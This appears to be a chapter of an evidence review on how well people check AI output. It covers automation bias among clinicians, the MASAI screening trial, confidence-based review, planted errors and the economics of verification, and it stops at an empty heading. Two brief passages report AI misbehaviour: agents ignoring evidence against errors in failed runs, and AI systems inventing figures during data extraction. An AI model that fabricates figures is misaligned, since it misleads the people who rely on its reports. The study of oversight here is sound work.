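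Links to sources should help people catch errors by letting them compare the answer with evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians had to judge whether each passage supported the system's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

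The system raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They did not defer to the system blindly. They adopted its answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

The second figure combines two very different situations. When physicians judged that none of the citations supported the wrong advice, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but when they judged that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians often didn't notice when this happened.

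The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of the contrast. But the contrast fits other findings on explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect.

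### When errors are rare

In the second round of their experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI system's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. They warned raters that the system could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but didn't mention the planted errors. Raters then recorded how much they agreed with each score. If a rater chose one of the two lowest levels of agreement for a wrong score, the researchers counted the error as caught.

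By this measure, the raters caught 44% of 26 planted errors and had a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off, the largest gap the scale allows. Some of the missed errors may have been differences of opinion, because rating a lesson is partly a matter of taste and the raters had agreed only moderately with each other when they worked alone.

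Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a checker performs exactly like these raters. She catches about 9 of the errors and misses the other 11. She also flags about 98 of the 980 correct outputs, so only about one in twelve of her flags is a real error. After following up a few dozen flags, she might well start to ignore her own suspicions.

Her real catch rate would probably be lower. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores they showed, so errors were common in their experiment. When errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them, according to research that Naito cites.

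A checker might miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, even if she looks just as hard. Suppose that 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones contain a passage she finds doubtful, and that she rejects an output only when it is more likely wrong than right. If 20% of all outputs are wrong, an output with a doubtful passage has a 67% chance of being wrong, so she would reject it. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 14%, so she would approve it. The share of wrong outputs she catches would therefore fall from 80% to zero.

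The example shows how a person can notice the signs of an error, reason correctly about the odds, and still let it through, though real checkers would change less abruptly. The checker's rule is sensible if a needless rejection does as much harm as an escaped error. But if an escaped error takes ten hours to fix, as in the earlier example, a 14% chance of one is well worth a closer look.

Experts don't always adopt an AI system's rare errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung tissue samples with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 32 readings, the pathologists were less accurate after seeing its answer, and only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

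That is far less deference than the radiologists showed towards the simulated product. The errors in the lung trial were the system's own, whereas Dratsch and colleagues planted theirs after an initial run of correct outputs. The pathologists could also examine the tissue directly, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is hard to check independently. However, the count of 12 covers only harm that the AI system caused. It leaves out AI errors that a pathologist missed but would also have made without the system, because those errors didn't reduce accuracy.

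### Noticing an error without changing the decision

Dong and colleagues also recorded how often the raters revised their own scores after seeing the AI system's. The raters did so in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error and in 17% of the 960 cases in which the system's score was about right. The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

Keeping her own score may be the right response when a rater spots a planted error. The raters had already scored every video alone, so a rater who kept her score avoided the AI's mistake. In ordinary review, the checker often has no earlier answer to keep, and if she doubts an AI draft but does nothing, the draft goes out unchanged.

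Doubting an AI answer didn't reliably protect physicians from error in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. They diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, they tended to rate it neutrally or negatively, yet their second diagnoses were often no better than the first, and some were worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't help. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens.

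A checker usually needs something more definite than unease to reject an answer. The programmer in the double-charge example felt uneasy about the first repair, but she had no grounds for rejecting it until she wrote a test that it failed. A colleague who felt the same unease but had less time might have approved it.

### Experience and training

People with more experience in the subject catch more errors, but they still miss many. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct grade when the suggested grade was wrong, yet they failed more than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern elsewhere, with trainees and non-specialists agreeing more often with incorrect AI output. Specialists know more that could help them contradict the system, but their knowledge may be narrow, as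 the teaching experts found with cell division.

There is less evidence on training in the use of AI. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken the 20-hour course, but it didn't fully protect them from wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again put errors into three of six recommendations. All 72 physicians had training in AI, but those who also saw cues about how accurate the recommendations were likely to be scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

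### Whether it makes sense to check so little

Some of these people may have had good reasons not to check more. Under the optimal-checking model, a person who loses little from a missed error should spend little time looking for one, and a physician who misdiagnoses a fictitious patient harms no one. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that found that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Time also affects how much people check in real work. Naito cites research that found that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

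This explanation is hard to rule out for the consultants mentioned earlier, who worked faster but were wrong more often when they used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants may have had no warning that GPT-4 would fail. On tasks it handled well, consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25% faster.

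Lijo suggests two ways to test whether people miss errors because their trust is misplaced or because they decide the answer isn't worth more time. Researchers could vary what depends on the answer, or they could tell people how often the model is wrong.

Saving effort is a poor explanation for missed errors when people have already done the work. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had answered each question alone and judged every citation before deciding whether to change their answers, so abandoning a correct answer saved them no effort. The experts who estimated tumour cells had also made their own estimates before they adopted the AI system's.

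A physician might still reasonably follow an adviser who is right more often than she is. The dermatology system was right on about 86% of the questions eligible for the experiment, while the physicians alone were right on 71%. Changing an answer usually helped, and the 23 harmful changes could be seen as a consequence of following advice that also led to 110 helpful ones. The radiologists' trust was mistaken but not careless, because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which the experimenters had arranged to mislead them.

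In 23 cases, a physician thought that a source supported the system's wrong answer, and in 15 of them she gave up a correct answer, although no source could have established the wrong one. A sensible policy of deferring to a better adviser doesn't explain these misreadings. Higher stakes might persuade a consultant to check an answer he would otherwise have accepted, but they would do less for a physician who has read the source and believes it supports the answer.

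## Which forms of oversight work, and how well

A reminder to be careful would have done little to help the physicians who misread a source. An employer can instead change which cases reach the checker, what she sees first, and what accompanies the AI system's answer. Researchers have tested few of these arrangements in real work, and the most thorough tests have been in breast cancer screening. Evidence for most of the others comes from laboratory experiments or from calculations that rely on assumptions about how well people check.

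### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of diagnoses right, an AI system alone gets 80% right, and the doctor gets 76% right when she reviews the system's answers. The system has helped the doctor, but its unreviewed answers would have been right more often.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that results for accuracy, error and quality could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a checker does.

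The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis discusses, show both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

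Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in a largely new set of experiments, all with generative AI. There had been some reason to hope that it would disappear with newer systems, because the earlier meta-analysis, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. In the new set, across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that loss to 0.20.

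AI agents found the papers for this newer synthesis, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI system from a different company checked its own samples of 30. The AI system found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. Even if it missed nothing in its sample, almost 10% of all the papers could still contain errors. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI systems sometimes omit outcomes or invent figures when they extract data.

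Neither synthesis shows that firms should remove human checkers. Average performance can hide a rare disaster that a person would have prevented, and it doesn't measure what people learn from checking. But a firm can't assume that a person's approval makes the AI's work more accurate.

The 2026 synthesis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, so this finding is only suggestive. A large trial in Sweden, however, tested one way of dividing work between radiologists and an AI system.

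### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and some hold a conference to settle difficult cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. This resembles the monitoring work that Bainbridge thought people do badly, and there are too few radiologists to do it.

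The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used an AI system, Transpara, to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the system never cleared a woman by itself.

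Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. After a few exclusions, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post). The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with earlier results on detection and workload from the summary in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

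| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. In each group, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

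With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with much less reading and no more false alarms. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had been less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the increase in detection fell just short of statistical significance, and that radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests, compared with 2.0% in the other group.

The final analysis mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would let more interval cancers through than double reading. Gommers and colleagues wanted to rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. They could therefore conclude that AI-supported reading was not worse by their standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

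In groups of this size, the rates amount to about 75 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early helps if they would have become dangerous later, but a woman whose cancer would never have made her ill is treated unnecessarily. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

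Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of the errors that get past checking. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had an interval cancer. They saw signs of cancer in the images of only 37 women (31%). Closer reading would probably not have caught the other cancers.

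The trial changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so the effect of each can't be separated. It also didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the system's mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening that had reported results at the time. Other screening studies had similar findings, but they didn't assign women at random.

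A hospital that copies the arrangement may also get different results if it uses another version of the software. When researchers ran two versions on past mammograms, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, which MASAI used. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule a single reader would have examined most of those mammograms.

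### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

A firm can save more labour if people check only the cases in which the AI system's confidence is low, but then nobody checks the mistakes it makes with high confidence. How well this works depends on whether the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records. Most of the researchers work at the company Scale AI. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Under the review rule, the hospital accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

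Let c be the share of verdicts the hospital accepts without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers chose a threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that R was at least 76%. The table compares two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. Its third row follows from the formula.

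| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of verdicts accepted without review | About 78% | About 84% |
| Estimated reliability of the arrangement | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5 to meet the same target, although the two systems were only 0.3 percentage points apart without review. It needed more because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even Sonnet 5's confidence only weakly indicated whether a verdict was right, and about one in six of the verdicts that skipped review was wrong.

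No clinicians reviewed cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of reviewed cases right, which may be too high, because those cases are likely to be hard and people often follow a wrong answer they have just seen. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians got 68% of reviewed cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. The assumption also caps reliability at 90%, however many cases the hospital reviews.

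Comparing systems at a single reliability target can be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct, yet clinicians had to review 61.9% of cases with Qwen and only 33.9% with MiniMax. Systems give their confidence in round figures, so the hospital can choose among only a few thresholds. The nearest usable threshold for Qwen overshot the target, with an estimated reliability of 87.4%, compared with 80.9% for MiniMax. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five levels of confidence and met the target only when a clinician reviewed every case.

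In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, people checked some of a language model's decisions about which articles reported a certain kind of cancer drug trial. As a result, they had to label about 80% fewer articles. The combined approach scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of how well it found the relevant articles and left out the others. Sorting articles is much easier than auditing a patient's record, so the approach may not save as much work there.

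### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A checker who gives her own answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Several experiments in the previous section worked this way, and participants' answers usually improved after they saw the AI's. In the teaching-video experiment by Dong and colleagues, for example, raters' average error on the five-point scale fell from 0.87 points when they scored alone to 0.73 after they saw the AI's unaltered scores.

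Part of that gain may be an artefact. The raters were scoring the same videos for a second time, and the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, so raters could have appeared more accurate just because they moved closer to the AI's assessment.

None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. They show that people gain from AI advice after judging alone, but not that this order is better than the reverse. Judging alone first doesn't stop people from giving up correct answers, as some of the experts who estimated tumour cells did.

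Breast screening again provides the closest thing to a field test. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to their consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than ordinary double reading. But the AI served as an additional reader, so the gain may not have come from hiding its result. Two radiologists also still had to read every mammogram.

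Elsewhere, too, an expert who did the whole task before looking at the draft would save no labour. Writing down a quick diagnosis or sketching a repair takes much less time, so forming a judgement before seeing the draft is most practical where the checker can do it quickly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends some variants that take less work. The system can show a range instead of a single figure, and the checker can give a written reason whether she agrees or disagrees. The book presents these as known remedies but doesn't measure their effect. There is some support for a related design, in which the system proposes a short list of answers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that people were more accurate on certain tasks when they had to choose from such a list, though they will be wrong if the right answer isn't on it.

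### Explanations

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence. In the 2026 synthesis, compared with working alone, people improved more when the AI explained its answers. A re-analysis of the older experiments suggests why the results vary.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, humans and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and so includes no gain. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

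Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check how reliable the AI is. Someone who finds out which answers were right may notice, for example, that the system's reasoning is usually sound on common diseases and poor on rare ones. Without that feedback, a convincing explanation may make them more willing to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong.

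This comparison is between different experiments. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants feedback, and none tested its effect by giving it to some people and not others. Professionals may also wait months to learn whether an answer was right, or never find out, as when a doctor decides against a biopsy.

An explanation could help without feedback if it points to something the checker can test. In the double-charge example, the AI system might explain that its repair checks for an existing payment before resending the request, so no customer can pay twice. That sounds right, and a reviewer could accept it. If the system instead supplied a test that delays the first payment, she could run it and see the second charge.

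### Sources and tests attached to the answer

Lijo's formulas predict that attaching tests and sources to AI-generated work makes checking it faster and more thorough, but there is little direct evidence of how much time this saves. Sources can also mislead a reader who misjudges what they prove, as happened in the dermatology experiment. A passage that addresses the exact claim should be easier to judge than a link to a whole article, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

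A test has a similar weakness, because it covers only the situations its author thought of. The faulty repair passed the shop's existing tests, and a system that fails to handle slow payments in its code may also leave them out of the tests it writes.

Evidence of an error also helps only if someone acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 95 tasks that groups of AI agents had failed. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An AI system did the labelling and the sample contains only failures, so the figures don't show how often a human overseer would have noticed. But they suggest that a reviewer reading the record could often find a reason to intervene.

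The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the work and became visible much later, so a reviewer would have to look near the beginning to find it. This is an argument for having reviewers approve an agent's plan and early decisions as well as its final result.

How well such approvals work is harder to measure than how well a review threshold works. Researchers can test many thresholds on the same saved answers, but when a person corrects an agent halfway, everything it does afterwards may change. Chatrath and colleagues point out that each such arrangement therefore needs its own runs or a simulation.

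### Measuring checkers with planted errors

A firm that adopts any of these designs still has to find out how well its own staff check. It can plant errors in some drafts and count how many the staff catch, whether or not it pays a bonus for catching them.

The catch rate a study measures depends on which errors it plants. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's scores but analyzed only 26. They dropped cases in which the experts disagreed too much or a rater would have needed knowledge from outside the video. The raters' 44% catch rate therefore applies to errors they had the means to find. They would probably catch a smaller share of the kinds that were dropped.

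The researchers also report a measure that doesn't depend on how much disagreement counts as catching an error. In comparisons between a planted error and a correct score, raters agreed less with the error about 77% of the time. This was a laboratory exercise with 12 people and 12 videos, so another group could do considerably better or worse.

A firm must plant many errors to judge one checker. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%, but few firms could invent a hundred believable mistakes for each checker. Pooling results across a team produces an estimate sooner, but it hides the members who approve everything.

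Ordinary records can expose reviewers who approve drafts without checking them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often a reviewer overrides the system with how often the system is known to be wrong. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer has approved 100 drafts in a row, the chance that all of them were right is about 0.6%. The comparison can't identify a reviewer who rejects the occasional draft at random, so the paper also proposes planting errors, recording the reviewer's judgement before she sees the system's, and regularly testing whether she can do the task unaided. The paper doesn't test whether these indicators improve oversight.

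Checking a random sample of approved work is simpler, but it stops few errors directly. A second reviewer who checks every tenth draft and finds 80% of its errors catches only 8% of the errors the first reviewer let through. The sample is more useful for estimating how many errors get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing cases in which the person agreed with the system, because rubber-stamping would show up there.

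### The designs compared

| Design | Best evidence | Gain | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides with the AI's answer in view | Two syntheses of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues | Better results than people alone | A person's time on every case | Often does worse than the AI alone where the AI is stronger |
| AI assigns one or two readers | Randomised field trial (MASAI) | 29% more cancers found, 44% less reading | Performance needs rechecking when the software changes | A cancer with a low score gets only one reader |
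| AI as a hidden third reader | Field study (ScreenTrustCAD) | Better than double reading | Two people still read every case | People may dismiss the AI's extra cases |
| Review of uncertain cases | Simulation with real AI answers and assumed reviewers | 30% to 39% review met a 76% target for two systems | Needs cases with known answers to set the threshold | Confident errors go out unread |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | Laboratory experiments with no group that saw the answer first | People improve on their first answers | The person does much of the task herself | People still abandon correct answers |
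| Explanations | Re-analysis of experiments by Berger and colleagues | Possible gain when people also get feedback | Time to read them and to provide feedback | A wrong answer becomes more convincing |
| Attached sources | Laboratory experiment with 46 physicians | Correct answers usually survive when people see that the sources don't fit | Time to read each source | People think a source proves more than it does |
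| Attached tests | Calculation only | Faster and more thorough checks, in theory | Someone has to write good tests | Tests miss the same cases as the work |
| Approval of an agent's early decisions | Analysis of failed runs without human overseers | Could stop an error before it spreads | Frequent interruptions | Nobody acts on the evidence in the record |
| Planted errors | Laboratory experiment with 12 raters | An estimate of the catch rate | Believable errors take time to invent | Planted errors are easier to find than real ones |
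| Random audit | Calculation only | An estimate of how many errors escape | Full examination of each sampled case | Most errors fall outside the sample |

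## What happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it

Suppose five programmers at the online shop each spend an hour a day reviewing code, and the team produces 20 changes a day, so each change gets 15 minutes. If AI doubles output to 40 changes and review time stays the same, the team can give each change seven and a half minutes, or read half of them properly and approve the rest unread.

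The checking capacity of a firm, field or profession is the total time that competent people can give to checking. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the checking capacity. AI can raise V within months, while C grows only as fast as an organisation can find and train reviewers.

### What makes checking expensive

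Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this shortage. For every task, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person check the result. They set the cost of checking at

c = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the delay before an error shows, and S is her experience. A programmer's tools report some mistakes within milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to find out that she backed the wrong company. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

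Experts earn more, so their checks can cost more even when they work faster. If a reviewer has twice a colleague's experience and works twice as fast, but earns three times the wage, each of her checks costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease", which could lead firms to skip expert checks on high-stakes work.

The formula counts delay as a burden even when nobody is working, because somebody remains responsible for an error that may still be found. It has no separate term for reading time, which is the main burden in Lijo's model. It also gives each task a single delay, though different kinds of errors in the same work can take very different amounts of time to appear. The shop's tests catch most coding mistakes within seconds, but a double charge may take months to appear.

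In this framework, AI can do a task affordably if using it costs less than a person's wage. People can check a task affordably if the check costs less than the most anyone would pay for safety on that task. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. If AI can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

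The gap can understate the problem, because the two shares may cover different tasks. If each share is 60% but only 40% of tasks fall in both, the gap is zero, yet 20% of all tasks are ones that AI can do cheaply and nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call this group the "Runaway Risk Zone", and it is always at least as large as the gap.

They assume that computing power and data keep making AI cheaper while human time and experience remain scarce, and so conclude that the gap is widening. They don't estimate the cost of checking from data. The evidence they cite, which Murray recounts in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, measures what AI can do. It includes rising scores on coding tests and the growing length of tasks that AI can complete.

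AI might also make checking easier, for instance by writing tests. The framework counts any check that a machine can perform as ordinary automated work, so the shortage is only in checking that still needs human judgement. Catalini and colleagues expect that judgement to become scarcer as firms automate the entry-level work where people learn it, a claim the next section examines.

### Who gets checked when attention is scarce

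When there is too much to check, people have to choose what to examine, and an author's reputation is an easy guide. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a reader who can ignore a scientific paper, check it, or trust it without checking. She knows the author's reputation, defined as the probability that a paper by that author is correct.

Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct result and loses 2 from using a wrong one. Let the author's reputation, ρ (rho), be the probability that the paper is correct, and let c be the effort of checking it, measured on the same scale. If she checks the paper, she uses it only if it is correct, so she gains ρ − c on average. She gains nothing by ignoring it, so checking is at least as good as ignoring when ρ is at least c. Compared with trusting the paper, checking saves her a loss of 2 whenever it is wrong, so checking is at least as good as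 trusting when 2(1 − ρ) is at least c.

She checks authors with reputations between 0.30 and 0.85 if a check costs 0.3, but only those between 0.60 and 0.70 if it costs 0.6.

| Author's reputation | Reader's choice when a check costs 0.3 | Reader's choice when a check costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 0.50 | Check | Ignore |
| 0.65 | Check | Check |
| 0.80 | Check | Trust |
| 0.90 | Trust | Trust |

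The opportunity cost of checking a paper rises even if the check takes as long as before. When writing becomes easier, authors produce more papers but readers have no more attention to give them, so a reader who spends an hour on one paper gives up checking another. As this cost approaches two thirds, the range of authors whom readers check shrinks to nothing.

When the cost of checking doubles, readers stop reading an author with a reputation of 0.50, although half her papers are correct. They also stop checking an author with a reputation of 0.80 and simply trust his papers, although one in five is wrong. If reputations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of authors whom readers check would fall from 55% to 10%, and the average error rate among the papers they trust would double from 7.5% to 15%.

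Kuhle also applies the model to journals, where ignoring means rejecting a paper without sending it to referees, and trusting means accepting it on the author's name. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites, referees judged the same paper but saw different author names. Among those who saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection. The share was 48% among referees who saw no name, and 23% among those who saw only the other author, a Nobel laureate. Those referees did review the paper, so the experiment shows that reputation influences judgement, but not that a shortage of attention leads journals to skip review.

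In the model, reputations are accurate and fixed. In practice, a newcomer nobody reads can't earn a reputation, and an established author who starts publishing careless AI drafts may keep a good one for years. Both would make the problem worse than it is in the model.

AI could also help the excluded authors. If it halves both the effort of writing and the attention needed to check the work, readers check the same range of authors as before. If it reduces the attention needed for checking faster than the effort of writing, the range widens, so readers consider more unknown authors and examine more of the famous ones.

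### When reviewers withdraw

Kuhle assumes that the supply of attention stays the same, but peer reviewers are mostly volunteers and can decline to review. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4% to 6% a year.

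In data from a major submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, so editors went from sending 2.3 invitations per acceptance to sending 4.5. Editors therefore seem to find it harder to recruit reviewers. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so researchers probably agreed to about as many reviews as before.

Achim uses a model to show how the number of hours reviewers offer could fall. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it is. Ambitious work is hard to produce, which discourages weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. When AI makes it easy, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily, and the editor needs more reviewer time to tell the two groups apart. An hour of reviewing then contributes less to knowledge on average. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they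 expect to contribute to knowledge, so they offer fewer hours.

Beyond a certain point, making research easier to produce stops adding to the knowledge that reviewers have confirmed, and may reduce it. This happens even if the editor uses reviewers as well as possible. If the editor could see the quality of each paper directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce confirmed knowledge.

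Readers in Kuhle's model ignore weak research, whereas the editor in Achim's model gives it more scrutiny than it deserves, because its authors would otherwise gain more by passing it off as something better. The results differ because Kuhle's readers know how reliable each author is. A journal that can't tell weak submissions from strong ones may waste its reviewers' time on the weak ones.

### What has happened in software teams

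The most detailed field evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their monthly number of merged code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output per developer rose by about 12% when developers began using AI. It kept growing with use, but only in the tenth month did it reach almost double. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

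Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People more often approved changes without comment, which may indicate shallow oversight.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed the same, as did fixes after merging. The tools may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the missing reviews might have caught few errors anyway. But with twice the output, the same rate means about twice as many changes to undo. The rate also doesn't capture errors nobody noticed or what reviewers would have learned from reading the code.

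He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it gave developers unlimited use of AI tools. Developers chose when to start using them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software for users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A shortage of reviewers could explain part of the difference, but so could delays in design and testing or a lack of demand for more releases.

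*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that review is also getting thinner in open-source AI projects. As output grew, people made fewer review comments per line of code, and far fewer on code from fleets of automated accounts. Comments per line are a rough measure, since AI may write longer code that needs no more discussion. But some researchers at AI companies describe the same trend. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

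### Limiting the flow

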